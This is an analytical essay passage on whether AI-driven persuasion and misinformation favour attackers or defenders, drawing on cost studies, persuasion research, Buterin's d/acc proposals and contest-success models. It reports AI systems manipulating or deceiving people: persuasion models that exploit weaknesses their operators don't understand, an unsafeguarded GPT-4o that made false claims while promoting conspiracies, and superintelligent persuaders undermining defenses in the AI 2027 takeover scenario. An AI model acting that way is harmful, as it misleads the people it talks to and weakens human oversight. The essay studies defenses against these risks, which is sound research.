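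Detection does not fully solve the problem either. In tests of Grover, an AI system that generates fake news, articles that got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards unless the detector was trained on many of them. A detector for fake voices might require monitoring private calls and would sometimes flag real voices as fake.

Shevlane and Dafoe call their analysis preliminary. They claim only that social weaknesses are harder to patch on average, and they expect some technical, institutional or behavioral solution to work in many cases. They also study the effect of publishing research, not the effect of growing investment. As budgets grow, defenders may be able to afford fixes that are too expensive today, which would shift the balance in their favor.

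The difficulty of patching produces offensive scaling only if no amount of investment can fully protect the defender. The voice example suggests that full protection may be out of reach because people need to trust some of what others tell them, so they cannot close the weakness without losing something valuable. If even a well-protected person is fooled by a small share of attempts, local defense superiority fails, and more attempts produce more successes. This argument is more convincing for individuals than for institutions. A company can require its staff to call back on a known number before sending money, which blocks the fake executive even if nobody can tell the voices apart.

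### What it costs to refute a false claim

The software developer Alberto Brandolini tweeted that refuting bullshit takes ten times as much energy as producing it, a claim now known as Brandolini's law. *Slopaganda* (2025), a paper on propaganda made with AI, uses the law to explain why debunking is so difficult, but calls the tweet facetious. *Brandolini's Law*, an explainer for general readers, describes the law as a general observation that is sometimes wrong.

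Some cases are far more lopsided than ten to one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a pineapple importer made a video of false medical claims in about 15 minutes. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking it, which is roughly a hundred times as long if he worked eight hours a day. He had to call experts about each claim, transcribe the interviews and write an article that people would want to read.

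Refuting a false claim sometimes takes less work than producing it. A reader named Kaiser declared the law false in an objection included in *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on a statistics blog. Mathematicians need very little time to dismiss obviously bad proofs of famous problems, and a researcher who manufactures evidence probably spends longer on it than the critic who spots the statistical errors. The effort needed to refute a claim seems to depend on whether the error is visible in the claim itself or someone has to investigate what happened.

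Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, had seven AI models write false or misleading news articles on 60 topics, and then had an AI agent check the articles by searching the web. On average, an article cost 1.45 cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, a ratio of 12.4. Brandolini's guess was close to this average, but the ratio ranged from 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for those by Grok 4.1 Fast. Most of this variation came from the cost of writing, which ranged from 0.13 to 4.34 cents, while checking always cost between 15 and 22 cents.

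The ratio also depends on how the checking is done. Web searches, at 2.5 cents each, made up about two-thirds of the checking cost, and without them the ratio would be 4.4. The same mid-priced model checked every article, so the figure of 169 partly reflects pairing a very cheap writing model with a more expensive checking model. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) describes a cheaper system that checks a claim for about 0.4 cents, although this counts only the language model's fees and covers one claim, not a whole article.

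However, the agent in the study by Huang and colleagues could not settle claims that required an expert or private records. To refute a claim, someone also has to explain the result of the check and get people to read it.

It is unclear whether AI has widened the gap. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used job advertisements and news reports about Russian propaganda workers to estimate that a short post written by a person cost about 44 cents. A post written by AI without human review cost around one cent. Most campaigns would still want a person to review the posts, which limits the savings to about 70 percent. Review pays off roughly when

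α × p > 1

where α is how many times faster a person can review a post than write one, and p is the share of AI posts that are usable. For example, a worker who reviews posts five times as fast as writing them saves money if more than one post in five is usable.

Musser's estimate leaves out the cost of running fake accounts and finding ways to distribute the posts, which can exceed the cost of writing them, so cheaper text reduces only part of the attacker's costs. Defenders' costs seem to have fallen too. Yates took three days, while an automated check cost 18 cents, though the agent did not interview anyone. None of these figures compares the same pair of tasks before and after AI, so we can't tell from them which side's costs have fallen further.

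Unequal costs also do not produce offensive scaling by themselves. Suppose a rebuttal costs 12.4 times as much as a claim, so equal budgets buy one rebuttal for every 12.4 claims. In the earlier illustration, a thousand claims would then leave about 93 false beliefs, compared with 40 when there are as many rebuttals as claims and 100 when there are no rebuttals. Ten claims would leave 0.93, so the defender prevents the same share of false beliefs at both sizes. The cost gap makes the attacker stronger at every budget, but the number of false beliefs grows because the supply of claims is endless.

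### How persuaders could learn faster than defenders

Two essays written before ChatGPT's release discussed whether AI would shift the balance toward persuaders. One is *Persuasion Tools*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. The tools it describes include systems that test messages on audiences, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader on what to say next.

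Kokotajlo expected these tools to improve gradually and defenses to improve too, so that the overall shift "isn't huge." But Kokotajlo also considered more extreme outcomes possible, and gave a 5 percent chance that the problem would matter even more than AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Even a modest shift could make a society worse at noticing and solving its other problems.

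Kokotajlo's most relevant argument is that AI can give persuaders better feedback. People have learned to recognize older kinds of propaganda, but propagandists used to learn slowly, from noisy and delayed signals. An AI system that talks to millions of people can learn from all of them. Some tactics may work only after a persuader has refined them on many similar people, which no human has the time to do.

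Unlike the cost gap, learning from each attempt could make the attacker's advantage grow. In the missile formula, Q is constant, so the thousandth claim is no more convincing than the first. If the attacker learns, Q rises with A. If Q doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 by the time the attacker makes a thousand claims, a thousand rebuttals would leave 80 false beliefs instead of 40. Defenders can learn as well, so the result depends on which side gets better feedback.

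In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes gives a reason to think that more investment on both sides would favor persuaders. Developers can train a system to persuade by asking people whether it persuaded them, but to train a system to explain things correctly, they need experts to check the explanations. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay participants for 30 million ten-minute conversations. Their feedback is imperfect, because what people say straight after a conversation may not match what they believe or do later.

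Barnes nevertheless doubted that short messages from strangers could easily change people's important choices. Humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them, so any easy tricks should have stopped working long ago. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, but they can each give their time to only a few people. AI companions and assistants could remove this limit. Barnes considered three capabilities and estimated the chance that each would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, given about $100 million of dedicated work:

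| Capability | What would happen to about half of the people who use it | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | They trust the AI over other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it may lie | 15% |
| Companion | After some months they have an emotional bond with it, and it influences them as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They turn to it for advice that they cannot check, and let it filter their information | 30% |

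Barnes called these numbers "very made-up" and judged the threat to be perhaps a tenth as large as that from more standard alignment failures. In the essay's account of how defenders could win, truthful assistants and filters protect people who adopt them before persuasion becomes very powerful. If people wait, whoever controls the persuasive systems might take over the efforts to make AI truthful. The outcome would then depend on who invests first as well as how much each side invests, and a contest success function with only A and D leaves out timing.

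In a comment on the essay, Kokotajlo described a danger that doesn't require charming chatbots, in which AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective. Censorship weakens the defense by keeping people from seeing rebuttals. A government that controls the main channels could therefore win even if its critics wrote a rebuttal for each of its false claims.

### Whether attention limits the attacker

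The missile formula counts every claim as read. Simon and colleagues object that information has no effect until people see it, and that people have limited attention. False stories were already plentiful and easy to produce before generative AI, yet most people consumed very few of them. A small, active group consumed most of them, largely because its members distrusted institutions or were strongly partisan. If demand is the limit, more supply should change little. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) also notes that people may share false stories for entertainment or status, and that staying well informed often takes more effort than it is worth to them personally.

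Limited attention changes the earlier illustration considerably. Suppose a person can take in only 50 messages, counting both claims and rebuttals. Ten of each still leave an average of 0.4 false beliefs. With a thousand of each, the person sees about 25 claims and 25 rebuttals, so the average cannot exceed 2.5, compared with 40 in the original illustration.

But if the person sees a random selection, almost none of the 25 rebuttals they see will answer any of the 25 claims they see, and the average is very close to 2.5. If a platform attaches each rebuttal to the claim it answers, the average is only 1. Limited attention caps the attacker's gains, but a flood of messages can also separate claims from their rebuttals, so how platforms display rebuttals may matter more than how many there are.

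Successes against the same person also don't simply add up. A voter who believes 40 false stories about a candidate still has only one vote. Repeated attempts can also all fail. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal impact. If each advertisement had had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of changing a voter's mind, more than half of the voters would have changed theirs. Either the chance was far smaller, or people who ignored the early advertisements mostly ignored the later ones too.

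A flood of claims may reduce its own effect. In experiments, people are more likely to believe a claim they have heard before, but Simon and Altay report that this effect disappears when people distrust the source or think the information around them is of low quality. However, some attackers may be content with distrust or confusion. Musser notes that a campaign meant only to distract people may not need good posts. A meta-analysis that Simon and Altay cite found that people already tend to be too skeptical of true news, so making them more suspicious could do harm even if it protects them from false claims.

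The attention objection is strongest against campaigns that send many messages to people with settled views. It is weaker against fraud, because a fraudster can send one message to each of a million people. Each recipient has their own attention, and successes against different people add up. The fraudster still has to reach them, and Simon and colleagues consider the cost of reaching people a tighter limit than the cost of writing the messages.

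Conversation may loosen that limit. In a 2023 footnote, Simon and colleagues dismiss as entirely speculative the possibility that AI could form relationships with people at scale and then feed them false information, which closely resembles Barnes's companion. Long conversations with chatbots have since become common, so this possibility deserves more weight now. A companion that someone talks to every evening does not have to compete for attention in a crowded feed, but it does have to become and remain the one they talk to, which takes time and may be difficult if people can choose among many companions.

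Attackers can also target defenders' attention. Fact-checkers cannot check everything, so they prioritize stories that look important and credible. Huang and colleagues found that AI models could produce false articles that cite real institutions and seem to need urgent checking. A thousand such articles could do damage even if no one believed them, because fact-checkers might take longer to reach a false story that people do believe.

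## The case that defense against manipulation eventually catches up

The main reason to think that defense eventually catches up is that false claims could affect only a limited number of decisions, even though the supply of claims may be endless. A company approves only so many large payments each week, and a legislature holds only so many votes each year. A defender who protects those decisions does not have to answer every claim. The argument is stronger if defenders can share their work, discover tactics early and count on people being hard to persuade.

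### Protecting decisions instead of answering claims

Suppose, with invented figures, that a payments office approves 40 large transfers a week. Assume the worst: attackers have sent so many fake invoices and made so many fake calls that every transfer would go to a fraudster if nobody checked it. Let N be the number of decisions, D the number of checks and P the chance that a single check catches the fraud. If the office spreads its checks evenly, the expected number of bad decisions is at most

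N × (1 − P)^(D/N)

With P at 0.6, one check on each transfer leaves at most 16 bad transfers, and five checks on each, or 200 checks, leave at most about 0.4. The number of fake messages does not appear in the formula because the formula already assumes there are enough to corrupt every decision. Attackers can therefore double their messages without creating anything new to check, whereas in the missile formula each new claim required another rebuttal. If both sides keep investing, the defender reaches saturation and the balance moves toward defense.

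The result depends on the checks failing independently and on attackers being unable to lower P by studying them. Bono describes how P can erode in this way. Calling a supplier back on a known number holds up fairly well against a more skillful attacker, but relying on a clerk to sense that an email looks odd does not.

This argument is most convincing for institutions, where a few people make important decisions at known times. It fits elections badly because, although an election produces one result, millions of voters form their views over years, with no single moment when someone could step in and check. It also fits badly for pensioners who might send money to a fraudster, because they make a finite number of decisions but mostly make them alone.

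### Buterin's case for giving both sides AI

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, applies similar reasoning to far more powerful persuaders. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has one ending in which a superintelligent AI system kills almost everyone by 2030. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same. He argues that defenders should have much better tools too, since the scenario also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029.

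Most of Buterin's essay concerns biological weapons and hacking. Persuasion matters because it could make the other defenses useless. An AI system might convince enough people that they don't need to defend themselves, and that anyone who tries is a criminal.

Buterin proposes two protections. One is for people to get their information from many separate places. He thinks the internet is already fragmenting in this way and welcomes the change, even though it is chaotic. The other is defensive AI that runs on a person's own device and is explicitly loyal to that person. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone and checks web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors.

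If a person had such an assistant, a superintelligent persuader would face "you plus a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer acting on your behalf." A somewhat weaker analyzer could plausibly protect the user because it does not have to win the argument. It can look up a claim, notice that a message demands secrecy, or advise the user to wait a day. But a far more capable persuader could write messages in which the analyzer finds nothing wrong, so the size of the gap in capability matters.

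In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Buterin said the gap between the leading AI system and the rest depends on how they improve. If they all improve exponentially, the ratio between the leader's capability and the others' stays the same. If they improve faster than exponentially, the leader pulls away, and a sudden leap is the worst case. Suppose defenders are always six months behind attackers. If capability doubles every year, attackers are always about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every three months, they are four times as capable.

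Buterin accepts that defense is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead, so he favors spreading AI capabilities widely and warns against both hostility to open models and a race to beat China. He does not favor speeding up the most advanced AI. He thinks superintelligence would be safer in ten years than in three because defenders would have longer to prepare.

Buterin concedes that getting everyone to use defensive AI would be very difficult on the timeline of *AI 2027*. The smaller goal is to equip the people who directly make the important decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and programmers at certain companies. These people matter more than the general public if everything decisive happens within one election cycle, as it does in the scenario, and Buterin reports that many of them already consult several AI systems. He calls the arguments in his essay speculative, and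 Kokotajlo and others have replied to it.

The essay is part of a wider program that Buterin calls d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. The program aims to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving more power to central authorities. Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that these two goals belong together, because democracies do best when defense is easy, and when it is hard, people tend to fight until the strongest rules. The program also covers vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software.

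Information is an awkward case for the program. In the interview, Buterin says that any reasonable person would agree on who the attacker is in cyberdefense, but that people often disagree in information defense. Some Bitcoin enthusiasts, for instance, would call Ethereum a scam and Buterin a scammer. He therefore looks for defenses that don't begin by appointing an authority to decide what is true.

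### One piece of work that protects many people

Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, objected that defenders can fix weaknesses in machines but not in people. Buterin replied that people can put machines between themselves and the world. MetaMask, a program for holding cryptocurrency, blocks users from opening websites on its list of known scams. Each entry protects every user without teaching them anything, so it resembles a software patch much more than a public warning does.

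Sharing the result of a check also lowers its cost per reader. Huang and colleagues spent 18 cents on an automated check, which is almost nothing per person when a million readers share the result. But the attacker can show the same article to a million readers too, so sharing does not by itself favor the defender.

Defenders gain an advantage when attackers have to vary their messages to avoid a shared defense. At 1.45 cents each, a million different articles would cost $14,500 to write. One warning about a trick covers all of them if they all use it, and one rating of a source covers all of them if they all come from it. An attacker can get around a fact-check by making a new claim, but getting around a bad rating requires a new reputation, which takes longer to build. Effective tricks and trusted sources are probably much scarcer than new claims.

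People have shared the work of checking information for centuries. *Institutions of epistemic vigilance*, a paper on the newspaper press, defines such institutions as social systems whose function is to give audiences information reliable enough to change their beliefs. These systems need ways to assess accuracy so that readers don't have to check everything themselves. The paper also discusses how poorly these traditional institutions fit today's digital communication.

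Buterin's favorite modern example is Community Notes, a system on the social network X that adds corrections or context to posts. Users write the notes and other users rate them. If the notes with the most votes won, the larger political camp could always get its way. The system instead looks for numbers that best explain all the ratings together, using a model that is roughly

rating = user's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (user's polarity × note's polarity)

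Friendliness is how readily a user approves of notes in general. Polarity is where a user or a note stands on the main line of disagreement. A note scores well on helpfulness only if people who usually disagree approve of it, because when only one camp likes a note, the polarity term accounts for its votes.

For example, the novelist Stephen King wrote that COVID was killing more than 1,000 people a day, and a note pointed out that the figure was for a month. The correction suited one political side, but it was plainly factual and still received a high score.

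Community Notes has had trouble with speed and with organized attacks. Early in the war in Gaza, some notes appeared a day after the posts they corrected, after most readers had made up their minds. Buterin also describes concerns that large numbers of pro-Russian accounts were getting notes about Ukraine taken down. Even if a shared correction takes little effort per person, it protects only the people who see it in time.

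### Discovering tactics before attackers use them

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software, attackers do worse when both sides tend to find the same flaws. Something similar could happen in persuasion if attackers and defenders use similar AI models. A bank could use a model to find the best ways to deceive its customers, then prepare its staff and filters for those methods before any fraudster tried them.

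Suppose an attacker has 20 tactics and the bank has prepared for a tenth of all possible tactics. If they searched independently, about 18 of the attacker's tactics would catch the bank unprepared. Now suppose 16 of the 20 came from a model that the bank also uses, and the bank has prepared for everything the model suggests. Only the other four could catch it unprepared, and on average 3.6 of them would.

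This extends the theory well beyond Garfinkel and Dafoe, who made the point about correlation only for software. Knowing about a tactic also helps a defender less than knowing about a software flaw, because the bank still has to stop the tactic each time it is used. To test the argument, researchers would need to measure how often attackers' and defenders' models produce the same tactics, much as RAND estimated how often people rediscover zero-day vulnerabilities.

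Even in software, shared tools do not catch everyone. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes a model of the zero-day market in which better search tools help defenders most, because they let defenders find flaws that attackers have stockpiled. But Moussouris, who presented the model, said that specialists in offensive bug hunting don't use tools because "they're that good." A gifted con artist may also use tricks that no AI model would suggest.

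Attackers can also train a model to differ from ordinary ones. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) points out that developers can reward a model directly for persuading people. The model might then learn to exploit weaknesses that its own operators don't understand, and a defender with an ordinary model would probably miss them. Defenders could run the same kind of training. The paper cites evidence that AI models' judgments of what is persuasive agree fairly well with people's, so a defender could search for tactics cheaply without trying them on anyone. Attackers can save money in the same way. Correlation between models therefore helps defenders most against attackers who use widely available models without modifying them.

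### Why people are hard to persuade

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that people are already good at defending themselves against manipulation. *Epistemic Vigilance*, a paper he co-wrote with Sperber, Clément and others, proposes that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation. In *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier develops this into a theory of "open vigilance" and rejects the idea that the public is gullible.

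Mercier explained the evolutionary argument in another 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. If listening to others had done people more harm than good on average, they would have evolved to stop listening. Mercier thinks our ancestors started out suspicious and became more open, rather than starting out gullible and growing more suspicious through an arms race. Chimpanzees usually ignore a human who points to help them find something, because they have little reason to trust others. Humans could accept far more information because they became better at judging it.

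Mercier's *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) argues that people reject messages that clash with their beliefs unless they trust the source or hear a good argument. In experiments, people who confidently gave the wrong answer to a logic puzzle changed their minds quite easily once someone showed them the correct reasoning. But people have no such trust in a stranger's political advertisement and can't argue back, and Mercier concludes that they are "largely immune to mass persuasion."

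Evidence from real campaigns fits this fairly well. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Spending on the 2024 US elections still exceeded $15 billion. In a review of commercial advertising, raising the budget by 1 percent raised sales by an average of 0.12 percent in the short term. At that rate, doubling the budget would raise sales by only about 9 percent.

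Mercier also expects AI to help honest communicators. In the interview, Mercier put fake news at no more than 2 or 3 percent of the information on social networks. Suppose 97 articles in every 100 are reliable, and AI makes every article, reliable or false, 10 percent more convincing. The total gain would be about 32 times as large for reliable articles as for false ones. But Mercier granted that a respectable newspaper would be slower than a propagandist to let AI write its articles.

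For defense to catch up, people must be hard to persuade and become even harder to persuade as attempts multiply. Mercier's evolutionary argument gives some reason to expect this growing resistance, since people should pay less attention to a channel as it becomes less reliable. But they would then also miss the truths it carries.

Later experiments with AI have weakened the claim that people are nearly immune to persuasion. Felix Simon, who co-wrote *Don't Panic Yet*, now accepts that the most advanced models are persuasive. Simon's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* describes studies in which chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories and eased worries about the HPV vaccine. In a large study by the UK's AI Security Institute, chatbots persuaded people mostly by packing their arguments with information, and tailoring messages to each person helped only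 a little. Some of the most persuasive models were among the least accurate.

These results partly support Mercier, who always said that good arguments change minds. But people can't check 20 statistics from a chatbot during the conversation the way they can check each step of a logic puzzle, so a dense argument full of errors can pass for a good one. A review of his book *Not Born Yesterday* on the blog Traditions of Conflict had already objected that he underestimates self-interested manipulation, though it agreed that people resist new ideas by default.

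Simon still expects AI to have little effect on elections. The participants were paid to talk to the chatbots, but outside an experiment a persuader has to compete for attention. Simon also expects people to dismiss chatbots they distrust, as they already do with politicians and newspapers. So the case for expecting little effect now depends more on persuasive chatbots reaching few people than on people resisting them once they are talking.

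### When the trusted sources are wrong

A decision protected from manipulation can still be a bad one if the information behind it is false. A minister may have careful advisers and a loyal AI assistant, but if they all rely on figures from one statistical office and an attacker has altered those figures, every check they make will confirm the error.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an attacker controls the directory of phone numbers used for every check in the payments office. With 200 checks, the limit on bad transfers rises from 0.4 to about 2.4. More checks barely help, because they can never bring the limit below 2. A sensible attacker would target the directory instead of sending fake invoices.

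The defender can add a second, separate directory. If an attacker also has an independent 5 percent chance of controlling that one, the attacker controls both only 0.25 percent of the time. The lowest possible limit then falls from 2 to 0.1. This is the benefit of Buterin's less monolithic information ecosystem. There are also far fewer important sources to guard than messages to check.

But the sources have to be independent. Ten news sites that copy the same agency count as one source. A trusted source can also mislead people even when nobody has attacked it. Buterin blames centralized judgment for the World Health Organization's years-long failure to acknowledge that COVID spreads through the air.

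Systems that rely on many users have a different weakness, because an attacker can buy or create accounts. Buterin suggests designing them to limit the damage. For a system that funds public projects, Buterin devised a rule that caps how much money any pair of accounts can direct. An attacker who controls k accounts can then take at most c × k², where c is a constant, however much money the attacker puts in. Buterin hopes to find similar limits for systems like Community Notes.

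### When a filter blocks good arguments

A defense also has to let good arguments through, which is difficult when most messages are honest. Suppose 300 of 10,000 messages are manipulative, and a filter blocks 95 percent of them and 5 percent of the honest ones. It blocks 285 manipulative messages and 485 honest ones, so most of the messages it blocks are honest.

Mercier thinks that rejecting good information is a bigger problem today than accepting bad information. People who distrust vaccines or believe that an election was stolen have usually heard the accurate version and dismissed it. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) suggests that people give others' opinions too little weight as a precaution, because a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's perfectly. An assistant that only made its user more suspicious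 could worsen this problem.

But an assistant can warn users without blocking anything. Community Notes leaves the original post in place. Rabby, another cryptocurrency wallet, warns users who are about to send money to a new address and shows them what the transaction would do, then lets them decide. A short delay does little harm to an honest sender. Users can also keep the strictest checks for important decisions, such as how to answer a request for their savings, and let unusual opinions through easily.

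Mercier's theory suggests a more hopeful reply, because people who judge information better can safely accept more of it. If further investment cut both of the filter's error rates from 5 percent to 1 percent, the filter would block 297 manipulative messages and only 97 honest ones. The user would be safer and hear more good arguments. This works only if the investment makes the filter more accurate, because just making it stricter would block more of both kinds of message.

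Better technology may not make detecting manipulation fully accurate, because people disagree about what counts as manipulation. A charity might truthfully describe one suffering child to raise money for thousands. One donor might want a warning about such appeals, while another would resent it. If the assistant belongs to the user, as Buterin proposes, each donor can choose whether to receive these warnings.

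## The case that rival persuasion efforts cancel out

In elections, lawsuits and advertising, a persuader's main obstacle is often a rival persuader rather than the audience's resistance. If both invest more, the audience hears more arguments from each side, and these may offset one another, so that the extra investment favors neither side.

In *Persuasion as a Contest*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009) identified when rival persuasion efforts should cancel out. Economists already used contest success functions to study lobbying, advertising and lawsuits, but had not derived them from the way an audience reasons. Skaperdas and Vaidya did so, using a trial as their main example.

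### How the audience weighs the evidence

The plaintiff and the defendant each pay to produce evidence, and the court revises its beliefs and then decides. The same steps apply to a voter choosing between candidates or an official hearing two lobbyists. In each case the audience is Bayesian, meaning it starts with some belief about who is right and updates it by the rules of probability. It also takes evidence at face value, without considering how much each side spent or what it left out.

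Let b be the audience's initial belief that side 1 is right, from 0 to 1, and let e₁ and e₂ be the strength of each side's evidence. In the simplest version, the audience compares the evidence by its ratio, e₁/e₂. Skaperdas and Vaidya chose a ratio partly because experiments suggest that people perceive brightness and loudness in a similar way. Bayes' rule gives the audience's new belief in side 1:

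b × (e₁/e₂) / [b × (e₁/e₂) + 1 − b]

If the audience starts out undecided, b is one half and the new belief simplifies to e₁/(e₁ + e₂). Now suppose that spending R buys evidence of strength f(R), and that the audience chooses side 1 with a probability equal to its new belief. Side 1's chance of winning is then

P = f(R₁) / [f(R₁) + f(R₂)]

Economists call this the additive form. The same formula applies to an audience that always chooses the side it considers more likely, as long as the persuaders consider every possible initial belief of the audience equally likely.

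### When only the ratio of budgets matters

Suppose that the strength of evidence is a power of spending, so f(R) = Rᵐ for some positive m. If both sides multiply their budgets by k, then

P = (kR₁)ᵐ / [(kR₁)ᵐ + (kR₂)ᵐ] = R₁ᵐ / (R₁ᵐ + R₂ᵐ)

The k cancels, so doubling both budgets does not change either side's chance of winning. With m = 1, a side that outspends its rival two to one wins two-thirds of the time, whether the budgets are 20 and 10 or 20,000 and 10,000. Lynn-Jones assumed this property without argument when defining the offense-defense balance, but here it follows from testable assumptions about evidence and audiences.

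Only the growth in spending cancels out. The richer side keeps its advantage at every scale, and so does a side that benefits from the truth or from the audience's bias. Skaperdas and Vaidya add a number t, which is above one half when side 1 is right and can therefore find good evidence more easily:

P = b × t × f(R₁) / [b × t × f(R₁) + (1 − b)(1 − t) × f(R₂)]

For example, if b is 0.8, t is 0.6 and both sides spend the same, side 1 wins about 86 percent of the time. If m is 1, its rival would have to spend six times as much for an even chance of winning. Doubling both budgets leaves these odds unchanged too.

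The result depends on f being a power of spending. If evidence instead grows exponentially, with f(R) = e^(R/100), a side that outspends its rival two to one wins 52.5 percent of the time at 20 against 10, 73 percent at 200 against 100, and almost always at 2,000 against 1,000. If both budgets kept growing at the same rate, the richer side would eventually win almost every time. Each extra dollar seems unlikely to keep buying more evidence than the last, but the example shows that rivalry alone does not make spending cancel out.

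### When both sides have all the evidence they need

In another version of the model, each side either finds one convincing piece of evidence or finds nothing. Spending R gives it a chance h(R) of success. If only side 1 has evidence, it wins with probability (1 + a)/2. If only side 2 has evidence, side 1 wins with probability (1 − a)/2. If both have evidence or neither does, each side wins half the time. Here a measures how strongly unanswered evidence moves the audience. Multiplying each result by its probability and adding them up gives the difference form:

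P = 1/2 + (a/2)[h(R₁) − h(R₂)]

To see what growth does, let h(R) = R/(R + 100) and a = 1. This is a limiting case, because a is always below 1 in Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, and it means that a side with the only evidence is certain to win. Side 1 again spends twice as much as side 2:

| Spending | Side 1's chance of finding evidence | Side 2's chance of finding evidence | Side 1's chance of winning |
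|---|---|---|---|
| 20 against 10 | 0.167 | 0.091 | 0.538 |
| 200 against 100 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.583 |
| 20,000 against 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.502 |

At low spending, neither side is likely to find evidence, so the audience usually stays undecided. At moderate spending, side 1 often has evidence that side 2 can't answer. At high spending, both sides nearly always have evidence, and spending more makes almost no difference. Side 1's advantage is greatest, at 0.586, when it spends about 141 and its rival spends about 71.

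This rise and fall resembles OD-scaling and is a reason to expect small effects in heavily contested campaigns. If both sides already spend 100, an extra 10 from side 1 raises its chance of winning by 1.2 percentage points, but if both spend 10,000, an extra 1,000 raises it by less than 0.05 points. Rivalry, as well as resistance to persuasion, could therefore explain why 40 field experiments found no average effect from US campaigning. Researchers cannot easily distinguish the two explanations because these experiments add a little contact to a contest in which both campaigns are already active.

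Canceling out can still be expensive. Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2016), in *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests*, asked how much each side would choose to spend in order to win a prize worth v. Each side should keep spending until another dollar raises its expected winnings by only a dollar, which happens when

h′(R) = 2/(a × v)

where h′ is the rate at which extra spending raises the chance of finding evidence. With the same h, a = 1 and a prize of 20,000, each side spends 900. Both still win half the time, just as they would if neither spent anything. But if one stopped while the other continued, the one that stopped would win only 5 percent of the time.

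The rival's spending does not appear in this condition, so neither side responds when the other spends more. In Jervis's security dilemma, by contrast, when one state arms, its neighbors arm too. In this model, spending grows only for other reasons, such as a bigger prize or more powerful evidence. If the prize quadruples to 80,000, each side spends 1,900. But when one side has stronger evidence, the weaker side responds to an increase in its rival's spending by spending more, and the stronger side responds by spending less.

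### Why a draw is not safety

In the software model, an attacker has no usable flaws left once both sides invest enough, but in the difference form, a persuader who is in the wrong can still win half the time. Skaperdas and colleagues assume that when both sides produce evidence, the audience returns to its initial belief. The audience is then no better or worse informed than before, however much money the two sides have spent.

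Suppose a company sells a useless cure and spends 20,000 on promoting it to undecided patients. If nobody responds, the formula gives the company a 99.8 percent chance of success. If doctors spend 10,000 on rebuttals, the chance falls to 50.2 percent, but more spending on both sides cannot push it below half.

An attacker may also want only a draw. Skaperdas and Vaidya's *Contested Persuasion* mentions the tobacco companies, which obscured the evidence about smoking and health for decades. A smoker who considers the question unsettled may well keep smoking. The paper also warns that journalists who merely report each side's claims can make it harder to tell who is right.

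The audience can protect itself by demanding more certainty before it accepts a claim. Let g be how sure it must be before it accepts side 1's claim. If every initial belief is equally likely and both sides have their evidence, side 1 wins with probability 1 − g, so an audience that must be 90 percent sure accepts the claim only 10 percent of the time. A demanding standard makes true claims harder to accept as well as false ones, so it makes most sense when wrongly accepting a claim would do more harm than wrongly rejecting it.

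Equal growth in spending helps the truthful side if the truth makes evidence easier to find. Skaperdas and colleagues model this by replacing the two chances of success with t × h(R₁) and (1 − t) × h(R₂). Suppose side 1 is right, t is 0.75, a is 1 and both sides spend the same amount. Side 1 wins 52 percent of the time when each spends 10, 62.5 percent when each spends 100, and about 75 percent when each spends 10,000. Its advantage grows because side 2 can find evidence at most a quarter of the time, however much it spends.

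This advantage disappears if the dishonest side can make up evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told a version of GPT-4o without safeguards to argue for conspiracy theories, and more than a quarter of its checkable claims were plainly false. It raised people's belief in the theories by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against them. The average effect of a single conversation therefore showed no clear advantage for the truth.

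### If the audience knows it is a target

A persuader's evidence means less if the persuader would have found some even if the claim were false. Suppose a company can find a favorable study 75 percent of the time if its product is safe and 25 percent of the time if it isn't. An undecided audience that sees such a study should become 75 percent sure that the product is safe. But if the company can pay for so many studies that it finds a favorable one 99 percent of the time either way, the audience should stay at 50 percent.

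Skaperdas and Vaidya note in *Contested Persuasion* that many standard economic models assume sophisticated audiences discount political advertising so thoroughly that it has no effect. Such an audience doesn't need a rival to protect it, but it has to know who is behind a message and how hard they looked for evidence. Skaperdas and Vaidya think people seldom consider all of this, and cite psychological research showing that people mostly respond to the information in front of them.

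Someone who suspects manipulation but can't tell where it comes from might discount both sides equally. This lowers a in the difference form. If a falls from 1 to 0.5, the richer side's chance of winning when it spends 200 against 100 falls from 0.583 to 0.542. The audience becomes harder to sway with money, but it also learns less from a side that is telling the truth.

### Studies in which people hear both sides

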